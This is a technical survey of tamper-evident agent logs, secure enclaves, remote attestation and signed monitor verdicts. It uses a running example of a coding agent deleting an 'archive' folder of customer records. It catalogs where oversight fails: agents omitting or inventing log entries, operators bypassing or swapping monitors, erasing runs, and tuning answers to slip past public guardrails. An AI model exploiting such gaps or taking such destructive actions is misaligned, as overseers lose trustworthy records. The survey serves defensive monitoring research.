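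Sharif also addresses completeness more directly than most. At low trust levels an agent may write its own records, but the draft warns that it could then leave things out undetected. At higher levels, the draft recommends that a separate gateway or other program do the recording. Each session should end with a closing record that gives the record count and a hash over the whole session. The draft also suggests keeping a second copy in append-only storage controlled by someone other than the agent's operator, and comparing the copies every hour or day. Almost all of this is recommended, not required, so a log could follow the format and still depend entirely on the agent's honesty.

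The draft lets busy systems compute hashes later in batches, which brings back the delay before sealing that Nitro was designed to remove. The records also contain hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the text. An auditor can use them to check a stored transcript, but if the transcript is gone, the auditor can't recover the engineer's note from the log.

Privacy law also complicates logging, because people can sometimes demand that a company delete their data. In Sharif's format, a deleted record leaves a "tombstone" holding the original's hash, and the verifier has to accept a break in the chain at that point. The design in *aiAuthZ* avoids the break by chaining a hash of the content instead of the content, so the chain still verifies after an operator erases the content.

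#### AIVS

*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a file that packages a session's log with a program for checking it. The draft dates from March 2026 and was set to expire in September. Stone lists completeness among the properties the file proves, but defines it to mean that nobody has inserted or deleted actions in the chain. Stone acknowledges that a malicious agent could invent actions and still produce a valid chain.

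The hash also covers only seven fields of each record, including the tool's name, the time and the previous hash, but not the tool's inputs or outputs. The folder name is an input, so for the coding agent the hash would protect the fact that it called the deletion tool, but not which folder it asked to delete. A recipient would also be safer using their own checking program, because the one in the package comes from the party whose log they are checking.

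#### Halo-record and other tools

Halo-record, by Kuan, is a free Python package that records an agent's tool calls, model calls and approvals in a hash chain. As Help Net Security explains, an operator who holds the only copy of the chain can delete a day's records and recompute the rest. To address this, Kuan proposes an outside witness that stores the number of records and the chain's latest hash. He plans to fund the project by running a witness as a service. The *halo record* package page describes a command that checks the log's completeness against the witness. The check can reveal that records have disappeared since the witness's last update, but it cannot detect records the agent never wrote.

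*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that periodically places evidence of its log on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single operator controls. The paper lists completeness as a non-goal because the system can't guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

The table assumes that someone outside the operator's control holds the head, closing hash or equivalent:

| Proposal | Detects changed or removed records | Detects events never recorded |
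| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Audit Trail | Yes | Only with an independent recorder, which is optional |
| AIVS | Yes for removal, but changes only in the seven hashed fields | No |
| Halo-record | Yes, for records the witness has covered | No |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Yes, for records already anchored on the blockchain | No |

### Comparing the log with a second record

The most promising way to find missing events is to compare the agent's log with a record the agent doesn't write. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a constructed example in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The auditor narrows the claim to emails with attachments sent in March and uses three logs, one each from the agent, the server that grants permissions, and the mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through.

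For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in a chat window, and the gateway's log shows the delivery. The permission server's log is complete for that period and contains no approval for the email, so the firm's claim is false, even though the agent's log made the email look approved. For another email, the server's log for that hour was lost when the company moved its storage, so the auditor can't tell whether the email was approved. To support the claim, she would need evidence that the gateway captured every email and that each one had an approval.

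In the running example, the command runner can act as the gateway. If it keeps its own signed list of commands, an auditor can check the agent's log against that list for missing commands and for entries that match no command. This works only if the agent has no other way to run commands. The auditor can't check the model's reasoning this way, because the reasoning doesn't pass through a gateway and so leaves no second record.

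### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, this requirement now takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as certain systems for hiring or credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Sharif's draft still gives the original date of August 2026.

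The Act doesn't prescribe a log format, and Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system. A company could plausibly meet the basic recording duty with ordinary log files that its administrators can edit. Technical standards may add more specific rules. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* examines a separate draft from an IETF working group on agent permissions. The draft requires audit records to be tamper-evident, but its minimum fields include the action an agent requested and not details such as an email's recipient.

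A coding agent that tidies repositories would probably not count as high-risk under the Act, so any pressure to keep a verifiable log is more likely to come from customers. Kuan told Help Net Security that insurers are starting to ask about such logs and that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, now requires tamper-evident logging while an agent runs. He has a commercial interest in that demand, and he said Halo-record's current users are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

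## How a secure enclave proves what software it is running

The recorder is the program that writes the coding agent's transcript. If an administrator of the model server changes it to leave out the engineer's note, signatures and logs don't help. A trusted execution environment (TEE), or secure enclave, is designed to stop her from changing the recorder while it runs. It also gives the monitor evidence of which version of the recorder the server started.

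### Isolation and encrypted memory

On an ordinary server, the operating system can read and change every program's memory. The hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, can do the same. Anyone who controls either can copy the recorder's signing key or edit a transcript just before the recorder signs it.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is designed to stop a machine's administrators from reading or altering the program running inside it. According to the *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, an AI company that sells this kind of protection, the processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that it generates and that software cannot read. An administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data, and the processor can also detect tampering. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) adds that a TEE disables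 debugging features such as breakpoints, which would otherwise let an administrator watch or alter the running program.

### From small enclaves to whole virtual machines

Intel SGX, which reached the market in 2015, protects part of a single program. A developer has to choose that part and separate it from the rest. Early versions had only about 128 megabytes of protected memory, far too little for a large language model.

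Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP instead protect an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. Existing software can run inside it with few changes, which makes it much more practical for AI. The drawback is a larger trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. SGX can leave the operating system out of that base, but a confidential virtual machine adds its own operating system to it, including any bugs.

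Amazon's version, AWS Nitro Enclaves, are small virtual machines that have no storage or network connection of their own and communicate only with the machine that started them. Amazon's hardware and hypervisor provide the isolation, so customers have to trust the company that runs the data centre, whereas TDX and SEV-SNP are meant to protect them from that company. Amazon says its staff have no way to access the system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders can find such claims difficult to verify, although the security firm NCC Group has reviewed Amazon's.

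### Remote attestation, step by step

Isolation alone doesn't help the monitor, which can't see from another machine whether the model server has a TEE or what is inside it. Remote attestation is the procedure by which the TEE proves this. Its result is an attestation report, also called a quote, which in simplified form is

*R* = Sign(*H*(code), *n*, *u*)

Here *H*(code) is the measurement, the hash of the software loaded into the TEE, *n* is the monitor's nonce, and *u* is data chosen by the software inside. Suppose the company moves the recorder into a confidential virtual machine. The procedure is then as follows:

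1. The host machine loads the software into protected memory.
2. The processor measures what the host loaded. Each part of the software then measures the next part before starting it, from the firmware through the operating system to the recorder.
3. The monitor sends a nonce.
4. The recorder passes the nonce and its own data to the hardware, which adds the measurement and signs the result with a protected key.
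5. The monitor checks the signature and follows the certificates back to the processor's maker.
6. The monitor compares the measurement with the one it expects.

The measurements in step 2 usually form a hash chain. A protected register holds a value *m*, and measuring each new component changes it to *H*(*m* ‖ *H*(component)). Software can add to this register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so an altered recorder can't erase the evidence that it started.

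For the user data, the recorder can create a signing key inside the TEE and supply the hash of the matching public key. The monitor then knows that transcripts signed with that key come from the software in the report. Each part of the report blocks a different trick:

| Part of the report | What it proves | What an administrator could do without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement | Which software the machine loaded | Run a recorder that omits the engineer's note |
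| Nonce | That the hardware made the report after the challenge | Replay a report from before she changed the recorder |
| User data | That the measured software supplied this public key | Pair a genuine report with her own signing key |
| Signature and certificates | That genuine hardware produced the report | Write the whole report herself |

AMD and Intel provide a single 64-byte field for both the nonce and the user data, so software normally hashes the two together to make them fit. The monitor should also check the report's other settings, because a TEE in debug mode can have the right measurement and still be open to inspection, and old firmware may have known flaws.

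The signature can be trusted only while the signing key stays inside the hardware, and researchers have forged reports. The measurement also describes what the machine loaded, not everything that has happened since, so if an attacker later exploits a bug in the recorder, the next report may look the same.

### Who checks the report

Checking a report takes some expertise, because every manufacturer has its own format and certificates. The IETF's *RFC 9334* provides a common vocabulary for dividing up the work:

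| Term in RFC 9334 | In the running example |
| --- | --- |
| Attester | The confidential virtual machine that runs the recorder |
| Evidence | The attestation report |
| Endorser | The processor's maker, which vouches for the signing key |
| Reference Values | The measurements of approved software |
| Verifier | The program or service that checks the report against a policy |
| Attestation Results | The verifier's conclusions |
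| Relying Party | The monitor, which decides whether to accept the transcripts |

Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two ways to arrange these roles. On Intel machines, Cohere uses what the RFC calls the passport model, in which a service run by Intel checks the evidence and issues a signed token that the machine presents to customers. On AMD machines, Cohere uses the background-check model, in which a program on the customer's side sends a nonce and checks the report itself.

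The background-check model relies on fewer outsiders, and the customer gets a fresh report each time its program fetches the machine's encryption key, whereas an Intel token remains valid for a few minutes. But the token is much more useful to an auditor. As Cohere points out in its compliance guidance, Intel signs the token, while a temporary key inside the customer's own program signs the AMD result, so a third party can't verify that result later. A company that wants evidence for an auditor would also need to keep the original AMD report and its certificates.

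Cohere's app also shows a badge with each deployment's attestation status. Cohere's *Verifying deployment* warns customers not to rely on the badge, because nothing ties it to the machine that served a particular request.

### Finding out what a measurement stands for

A measurement is a number, and the monitor can check whether it matches an earlier one. But the monitor can't work out from the number what the software does, such as whether the recorder keeps the engineer's note. Someone has to read the source code to learn that, and show that the code produces the measurement.

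Building the same source code twice often gives slightly different files. For example, a build tool may insert the current time, which changes the hash. A *reproducible build* removes these differences so that anyone who starts from the same source gets an identical result. Pattern Labs and Anthropic break the process into three steps: compiling the program, putting it in a container (a package with the other files it needs), and turning the container into an enclave image. All three must be reproducible, or whoever controls the build can add a function that doesn't appear in the published code.

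If a build isn't reproducible, experts can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or the parties can rely on an outside organisation to build and vouch for it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is less strict and says the parties can often agree on signed files and measured builds without full access to each other's source code. That may be enough for business partners with a contract, but it gives an auditor much less evidence about what the recorder does.

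The tools that build the software need protection too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk showing that the build process for some SGX enclaves downloaded tools over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have inserted malicious code before the software was measured.

#### Public lists of approved software

The monitor also needs a current list of acceptable measurements. If the company sends it a private list, an administrator may be able to add the measurement of her altered recorder.

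A public append-only log makes this much harder to hide. Cohere publishes its expected measurements as signed releases and records them in Rekor, a public log for software signatures. On AMD machines, the customer's program installs a new list only after checking its signature, which ties the list to the approved release process and the log. Cohere could still approve bad software, but doing so would leave a public record. This works like Certificate Transparency, which also depends on someone reading the log.

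Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that public logs can also preserve attestation reports and code changes, so an auditor can later establish what ran on a given day. But he knows of only one professional audit of the software behind the smaller services he discusses, a 2025 review of a shared component called dstack. Volunteers have done most of the other work.

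Old entries on the monitor's list also cause problems. Suppose version 4 of the recorder has a serious bug that version 5 fixes. Both versions have genuine measurements, so an attacker can start version 4 and exploit the bug if that version is still on the list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave".

Some of the code may not be public. Cohere's documentation describes its own software as open source and reproducibly built, but Kerner (2026) reported in September, in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, that the company was still planning to open-source the full serving stack. Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that some firmware from hardware makers and cloud companies is closed source. Attestation can identify the version of that firmware, but outsiders can't inspect its source code.

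### Extending the protection to graphics processors

Large language models do most of their computing on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Until 2023, a TEE on the main processor (CPU) couldn't protect that work. NVIDIA then introduced a confidential-computing mode with its Hopper GPUs, starting with the H100.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how this mode works. When the GPU starts, it and NVIDIA's driver inside the confidential virtual machine agree on a shared secret. They derive keys from this secret to protect the data that passes between them. The GPU also produces its own attestation report, signed with a key derived from identities built into the chip. The monitor therefore needs two reports, one from Intel or AMD hardware covering the recorder and the rest of the virtual machine, and one from NVIDIA hardware covering the GPU's firmware and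 settings.

Trust in the system still depends on the CPU because the GPU only carries out the work it receives. Biderman, Narayan and Ré point out in *Mind the Trust Gap*, a Stanford project, that the program on the CPU handles the readable text and the model's weights and tells the GPU what to compute. An administrator who controlled that program could have a genuine, fully attested GPU process a question that the user never asked.

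Sources disagree about whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. Biderman and colleagues say that code and data there are encrypted. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, say that access controls keep outsiders out but that the contents are not encrypted. If the access controls work, encryption makes no difference against a remote administrator, but it could matter against someone with physical access to the chip.

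#### Several GPUs together

The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so the connections between GPUs need protection too. On Hopper, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe, which places eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them in one confidential virtual machine. Attestation covers the GPUs and the switches. Traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, is unencrypted, so the protection relies on assigning the whole group to one customer.

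The newer Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink traffic. NVIDIA says its B200 and B300 systems support up to eight GPUs this way. Yin and Wang transferred data between two protected B300 GPUs at 510 gigabytes per second. They also started protected groups of four, but a software bug prevented them from running a workload on all eight.

They also found a gap in the attestation. On B300 systems, the host machine runs the program that sets up the switches and decides where NVLink traffic can go. A customer can verify the virtual machine and each GPU, but not that program or its routing tables. NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends confidential computing to a rack of 72 GPUs, according to VentureBeat.

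### What the protection costs

Published measurements of the slowdown from confidential mode range from almost nothing to about 40%, mainly because the GPU still computes at nearly full speed but communicates with the CPU much more slowly. Yin and Wang found that a B300 ran a standard calculation at 99.8% of normal speed, but that one program could send data to the GPU at only 11 gigabytes per second instead of 55.

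In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) traced much of the slowdown to sending individual commands. Sending one command to a GPU took 15.7 microseconds with confidential computing on and 3.45 with it off. Their test program issued about 181 commands for each step of generating text, so each step took 2.41 times as long. When they recorded the commands in advance and sent them as a single group, the step took 1.04 times as long.

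Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured an H100 at Anonym, a Mozilla company. With protection on, users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first piece of an answer. The table compares the loss of overall capacity in the four studies:

| Study | Hardware | Loss of capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biderman and colleagues | One H100 | 22% for a model with 3 billion parameters, 0.3% for one with 32 billion |
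| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 15% for Mistral-7B, 17% for Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | 13% to 28% with standard software at full load, 1% at a low, fixed load |
| Asad and Grunseid | One to eight B200s | 1% to 3% when well configured, 30% to 40% with standard software |

Wang and colleagues report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference in speed by the protected system's speed instead of the normal speed.

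A 32-billion-parameter model lost 0.3%, while a 30-billion-parameter model lost 17%. One likely reason for the difference is that the smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the GPU spends less time computing between exchanges with the CPU. The studies also used different serving software.

The lowest slowdowns reported for Blackwell come from people with a commercial interest in confidential computing: Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang for Phala, which both sell it. Their explanation is still convincing, because changing the software removed much of the slowdown. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test by turning off one scheduling option. The slowdown is harder to reduce in training, where GPUs exchange far more data with one another. Asad and Grunseid measured a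 training slowdown of 10% to 13% on eight GPUs.

Attestation adds a short delay. Biderman and colleagues needed 2 to 6 seconds to check the CPU and GPU at the start of each chat. That delay is minor if the coding agent works for an hour, but the check would be far too slow to repeat before every command.

None of these studies tested a monitor that reads activations, which have to be copied from the GPU to the CPU. In Yin and Wang's tests, even a tiny copy in that direction took about 40 microseconds with protection on. As a rough estimate, copying 80 layers separately would therefore add at least 3.2 milliseconds per step, compared with about 30 milliseconds for a whole step in one of their tests. Copying only a few layers, or all of them together, should add much less.

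### Anthropic and Pattern Labs' design

*Confidential Inference Systems*, published in June 2025, sets out design principles for running a model so that neither the cloud company nor an intruder can read the user's data or the model's weights. The design assumes that an attacker may control everything outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), including the host machine, the network and the storage.

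At its centre is a loader, a fairly simple program that runs in the TEE, decrypts a model and passes it the users' questions. The loader contains no secrets, so everyone can inspect its code. It obtains the model like this:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key management system.
2. The loader starts in a TEE, copies in the encrypted weights and creates a temporary pair of keys.
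3. It sends the key management system an attestation report that contains the temporary public key.
4. The key management system checks the report, encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends it back.

Only the attested loader can decrypt the reply. An altered loader has a different measurement, so it never receives the key and can't run the model. Users can similarly check the report and encrypt each question so that only the TEE can read it.

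The design is only as secure as the rules for releasing the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the key management system belongs to an ordinary cloud account, an attacker who takes over that account can change the rules and decrypt the weights. The owner can instead run the system on its own machine or inside the TEE, but both are harder to build well.

The same loader can run many different models, so its measurement doesn't identify the model. If someone replaced the coding agent's model with a retrained version, the measurement would stay the same. To detect the swap, the monitor would also need evidence about the weights, such as a hash of them in the report.

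The paper offers two ways to include the GPU. One uses a GPU with its own confidential mode, such as the H100. The other attaches an ordinary GPU to the protected part of the CPU. Data then travels between them unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this approach as "not airtight".

### Commercial adoption

Apple, Meta and Google were early adopters. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI tasks too demanding for the company's devices, and that Meta built a similar service for WhatsApp.

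On September 16, 2026, Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, a service that gives each business customer its own deployment of Cohere's models. Kerner reported that customers pay nothing extra for the feature. It combines a confidential virtual machine on Intel or AMD hardware with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Every answer comes with an attestation certificate that the customer's software can check.

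OpenAI followed on November 25, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test of Private Inference with a small group of customers. OpenAI lists the product as an alpha version and has not announced a price. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the company is adding capacity for a wider release but has not said when that will happen.

### Using protection built for secrecy to prevent forgery

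Secure enclaves are mainly sold as a way to stop anyone else from reading a customer's data. A safety monitor needs assurance that nobody has changed the data, and several of the same features provide it. The enclave's measurement shows which recorder is running, whether or not the transcript is secret. Isolation prevents an administrator from editing the transcript in memory. It also keeps the recorder's signing key secret, so she cannot copy it and use it to forge transcripts.

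Encrypting the user's questions and the model's answers is more awkward for monitoring, because it keeps both the operator and any monitor that runs elsewhere in the company from reading them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want users to be able to confirm that the TEE doesn't save or log their data in a form that anyone can access later. The coding agent's recorder, by contrast, has to send a full transcript to the monitor. Attestation can support either promise, so a valid report is useful to the monitor only if the approved software keeps records.

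OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* describes an arrangement called Private Safety Processing, in which an automated system reviews content for safety and sends the full alerts to the customer. OpenAI sees only an alert's category and severity unless the customer shares more. Its staff therefore can't check an alert against the conversation that caused it, so it is especially important to prove that the automated review ran correctly.

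A TEE also can't make the operator use it. Cohere lists availability among the remaining risks, since whoever runs the machines can stop or restart them. An administrator could shut down the attested model server and move the coding agent to an ordinary one, which would produce no attestation reports. Unless the command runner refused requests from that server, the agent could delete "archive" with no trustworthy record of why.

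## Proving that a monitor ran and what it decided

Suppose the software company promises its customers that a monitor checks everything the coding agent does. Customers can't see whether the company keeps that promise. Monitoring costs money and slows the agent down, so the company might skip it when its servers are busy or switch to a cheaper monitor. Remote attestation can show that a machine loaded the promised monitor, but the machine could still carry out the request to delete "archive" without sending it to the monitor.

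Several systems published since 2025 deal with this by making the measured software produce a signed record containing hashes of its inputs and outputs. Either the hardware signs the record, as user data in an attestation report, or the software signs it with a key it created inside the enclave.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

A guardrail is a monitor that checks an AI system's messages or tool calls and can block them. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who offers an agent as an online service, keeps its design secret and claims to use a well-known open-source guardrail. Users see only the agent's answers, so they can't tell whether the claim is true.

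The proposed solution is a public program, the wrapper, which contains the guardrail and handles everything that enters or leaves the agent:

1. The developer starts the wrapper in a TEE, which measures it.
2. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover.
3. A user sends a message *x*. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the guardrail to its inputs, tool calls and outputs, and produces a response *r*.
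4. The TEE signs a report containing the wrapper's measurement and the value *d* = *H*(*x*, *r*).
5. The user works out the expected measurement from the public code, hashes the message and response, and compares both with the report.

Users have to infer the verdict from the wrapper's code, which they can read, because the report doesn't contain it. If that code releases only responses that pass the guardrail, a response with a valid report must have passed.

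Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and chat with people online, and ran it in AWS Nitro Enclaves. They then tampered with it in three ways:

| What they changed | Times detected | What gave it away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A line of the guardrail's code | 10 of 10 | The measurement |
| A random byte of the report | 100 of 100 | The signature |
| The response shown to the user | 100 of 100 | The hash of the message and response |

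The tests confirm that the prototype works, but they used only changes that hashes and signatures are designed to catch. They are much weaker evidence of its security against an attacker who looks for bugs in the wrapper.

Running in the enclave made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. In one test, the average response took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing a report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The machine cost about $140 a month, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one that could run OpenClaw (about $8), mainly because everything in the enclave has to fit in memory.

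#### What the report leaves out

In one experiment, the guardrail model, Llama Guard 3, didn't run in the enclave. The wrapper sent each message to an outside service and acted on the reply. A valid report therefore proves that the wrapper asked that service for a verdict, but not that the service used Llama Guard 3. Jin and colleagues note that the wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine service, and they let users decide whether to trust that service.

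They also built a demonstration on the messaging app Telegram, in which the report covers the response but not the user's question. In their example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency token, and the agent advises against it. Someone could place the same answer and report under a different question, and both would still pass verification. Even the full version of *d* has no nonce, so an old response to an identical question would also pass.

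#### Why it isn't proof of safety

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety, partly because guardrails make mistakes. On a set of real user conversations, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of its alarms were false. The 46% of unsafe content it missed would have got through with a valid proof.

Users need the guardrail's code to be public so they can know what the measurement stands for, but a malicious developer can test the agent against that code until it produces harmful answers that the guardrail accepts. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that shows users a valid proof while giving them false advice.

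The agent is another risk, because it runs inside the wrapper but isn't measured. If it can execute commands in the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents that consist of prompts and contain no executable code. That would seriously restrict developers whose agents need their own software.

### Signing a verdict together with what it judged

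An auditor who wants to know why the coding agent deleted "archive" needs the monitor's verdict itself. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system that signs its monitor's verdicts. The paper addresses a different problem, how to let several people use a language model on one another's private data. For instance, a doctor might ask which patient record matches certain symptoms without learning anything else about the patients. The model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), and a second model, the monitor, checks each answer for private details. If it finds any, a third model rewrites the answer.

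The enclave produces a chain of four attestations for each answer. With *n* as the verifier's nonce, they are:

*A*₁ = Sign(*H*(model weights), *n*)

*A*₂ = Sign(*H*(input), *n*)

*A*₃ = Sign(*H*(instructions, *A*₂, *A*₁, output), *n*)

*A*₄ = Sign(*H*(monitor, *A*₃, verdict), *n*)

Suppose the software company ran the coding agent's model and its monitor this way. *A*₁ would identify the model, and *A*₂ would identify the conversation it received, including the engineer's note. *A*₃ would link both to the request to delete "archive", and *A*₄ would link that request to the verdict "hold".

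Each step includes the earlier ones, so changing any part breaks the chain. If an insider removes the engineer's note from the stored transcript, the transcript no longer matches *A*₂. If someone attaches the monitor's "allow" for listing a folder to the deletion, that verdict still contains the *A*₃ for the listing. The auditor can check all this without seeing the model's weights if she has a trusted hash of them.

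However, Duddu and He's monitor judges the model's output, and *A*₄ has no separate hash of what the monitor read. The chain would prove that the coding agent received the engineer's note, but not that the monitor did. A monitor that saw only a request to delete a folder named "archive" might reasonably allow it. For the coding agent, *A*₄ would also need to cover the transcript given to the monitor.

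All four attestations also come from the same enclave, so a flaw in its software could falsify the whole chain. An auditor usually can't confirm *A*₃ by running the model again, because a language model's output is often partly random. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), which describes a small experiment in signing an agent's results, notes that its signatures tie a result to a particular state of the machine but don't show that the model could have produced only that result.

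#### Signing keys made inside the enclave

Duddu and He have the software create its own signing key inside the enclave, as the coding agent's recorder does, because having the hardware sign every attestation would be wasteful. A verifier checks the hardware's report on that key once and then only has to check an ordinary signature for each verdict.

Attestation increased running time by 0.02% to 0.18% when the hardware signed each record, and by about 0.001% to 0.014% when the enclave signed with its own key. The system also hashes each model's weights at startup, which took about a minute, and reuses the hash for every later answer.

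These percentages are tiny partly because everything else is slow. In one test, the main model took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds to answer a question and the monitor took 8.6 seconds to check the answer. The company would save far more time by using a faster monitor than by speeding up the proof.

An attacker who copies the enclave's signing key can sign false verdicts outside the enclave, so the verifier should regularly require a new key and a new hardware report.

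#### Batching

Duddu and He also use a Merkle tree to cover many results with one hardware report. Each customer's question and answer form one entry, and the hardware signs only the root. An inclusion proof lets each customer confirm their own result without learning anything about other customers' results.

In one application, going from two parties to six cut the time for measurement and attestation from about 10 milliseconds per party to just over 6. Batching suits an auditor who checks records later, but it is less useful for a live verdict, because the command runner would have to wait for the batch to fill before it could check the "allow".

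### A signed verdict for every action

A later system with the same lead author is much closer to the running example. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) proposes a way for regulators to test AI agents before companies release them. The agent and its monitor run in a TEE, and every tool call has to pass through the monitor, which allows or blocks it.

First, a planning model reads the user's request and writes a list of the tool calls it expects. It does this before the agent opens any files or websites, which might contain malicious instructions. The monitor then compares each action with the next one on the list, and the tool runs only if they match exactly and the action passes the other rules that apply. For each decision, the enclave signs

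Sign(*H*(*a*, *e*, *G*, *v*, *m*))

where *a* is the proposed action, *e* the expected one, *G* the rules that apply, *v* the verdict and *m* the hash of the log entry. Because the signature covers the rules, the company can't later claim that the monitor applied stricter ones. KNOX records blocked actions as well, so an agent's failed attempts remain visible.

The log entries form a numbered hash chain. At the end of the run, the hardware signs one report covering the head of the chain, the structure of the log and the enclave's public key. Producing that report takes about 4 milliseconds, compared with 0.1 milliseconds for a signature by the enclave's own key. In all the tests, KNOX added less than 1% to the running time of an agent already in a TEE. But the tools were simulated and returned placeholder results, so the tests are weaker evidence of how KNOX would handle a real repository.

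#### KNOX and the "archive" folder

KNOX might not save the customer records. The plan was complete before anyone read the engineer's note, so if the planning model had expected the agent to delete "archive", the action would match the plan and pass that check. KNOX would block the deletion if it wasn't in the plan, but it would also block any harmless step the planning model failed to foresee. Duddu and colleagues consider this acceptable in a regulator's test, where the share of blocked actions is useful evidence. It would be a bigger problem for engineers trying to get work done.

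A tool can also do things the monitor doesn't detect, such as opening a network connection from inside its own code. In a test of 100 violations, the monitor alone stopped 74, and adding operating system restrictions stopped all 100. But the hardware report doesn't directly show that those restrictions were switched on. Duddu and colleagues propose adding them to the measurement in future work.

If the host machine kills the process before the final report, the whole record in memory is lost. An administrator could use this to erase an embarrassing run. The regulator would notice only if she knew the run had started and was expecting a report.

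### Binding a safety score to a model and its answers

Companies also publish safety test results, and a customer may want to know whether the model answering her questions is the one the company tested, since it could have tested a more cautious version. The usual way to rule this out is to give an auditor the model, but companies want to protect their weights, and auditors want to keep their test questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them.

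Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use TEEs to meet both demands. Their method has up to three stages:

1. *Preparation.* If the model is too big for the enclave, the enclave compresses it and signs the hashes of the original and the compressed version.
2. *Audit.* The company and the auditor each send encrypted files to an enclave, one the model and the other the test. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score, with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model and the test.
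3. *Use.* A new enclave downloads those attestations and loads the model. If the model's hash doesn't match, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise it answers the customer's questions and signs each answer together with the question, the model's hash and the score.

The attestations from the first two stages go into a public log. If the model later gives a dangerous answer, the customer can take the signed record to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

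In the paper's pseudocode for the audit stage, the signature covers the hashes of the model and the test but not the score, which the enclave publishes separately. According to the paper's text, the attestation also binds the score, and an implementation would have to make sure it does. Schnabl and colleagues also leave out replay protection, which they say a real system would need.

The signed hashes prove that a compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In the experiments, a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B in the enclave answered 51.4% of a set of exam questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The two runs also differed in how much text the model could process at once, so compression may not explain the whole gap. Still, a customer using the full model should be wary of a score from a compressed one.

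#### Speed and cost

The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which had to use ordinary processors instead of GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues compared it with three setups that had no enclave:

| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
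| No enclave, L40S GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

The paper reports a 21.7-fold slowdown relative to GPU inference, but that figure matches the second row divided by the last, so it compares an ordinary processor with a GPU. The enclave run took about 48 times as long as the GPU run. At 1.84 tokens a second, a 200-token answer would take almost two minutes.

Most of the difference comes from the enclave's lack of a GPU. With the same number of cores, the enclave reduced speed by only about 10%, but it needed a larger machine, which more than doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues estimated that enclaves with GPUs could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

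Later work suggests that this was too pessimistic. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) produced similar proofs for test scores and individual answers on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. The method added less than 11% overhead to common operations, beyond the overhead of running in a TEE. It was much slower for datasets that stay on disk, because the software must hash each item as it reads it. Analysing a large collection of books, which is far bigger than most safety tests, took 577 minutes instead of 332.

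#### A test of a commercial model

In *Double Blind Evals* (November 2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues reported the first test of this kind to combine a company's secret model with another organisation's secret questions. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an H100 enclave on safety prompts that no model had seen, covering topics such as cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI systems, judged the answers. A similar test used private prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute.

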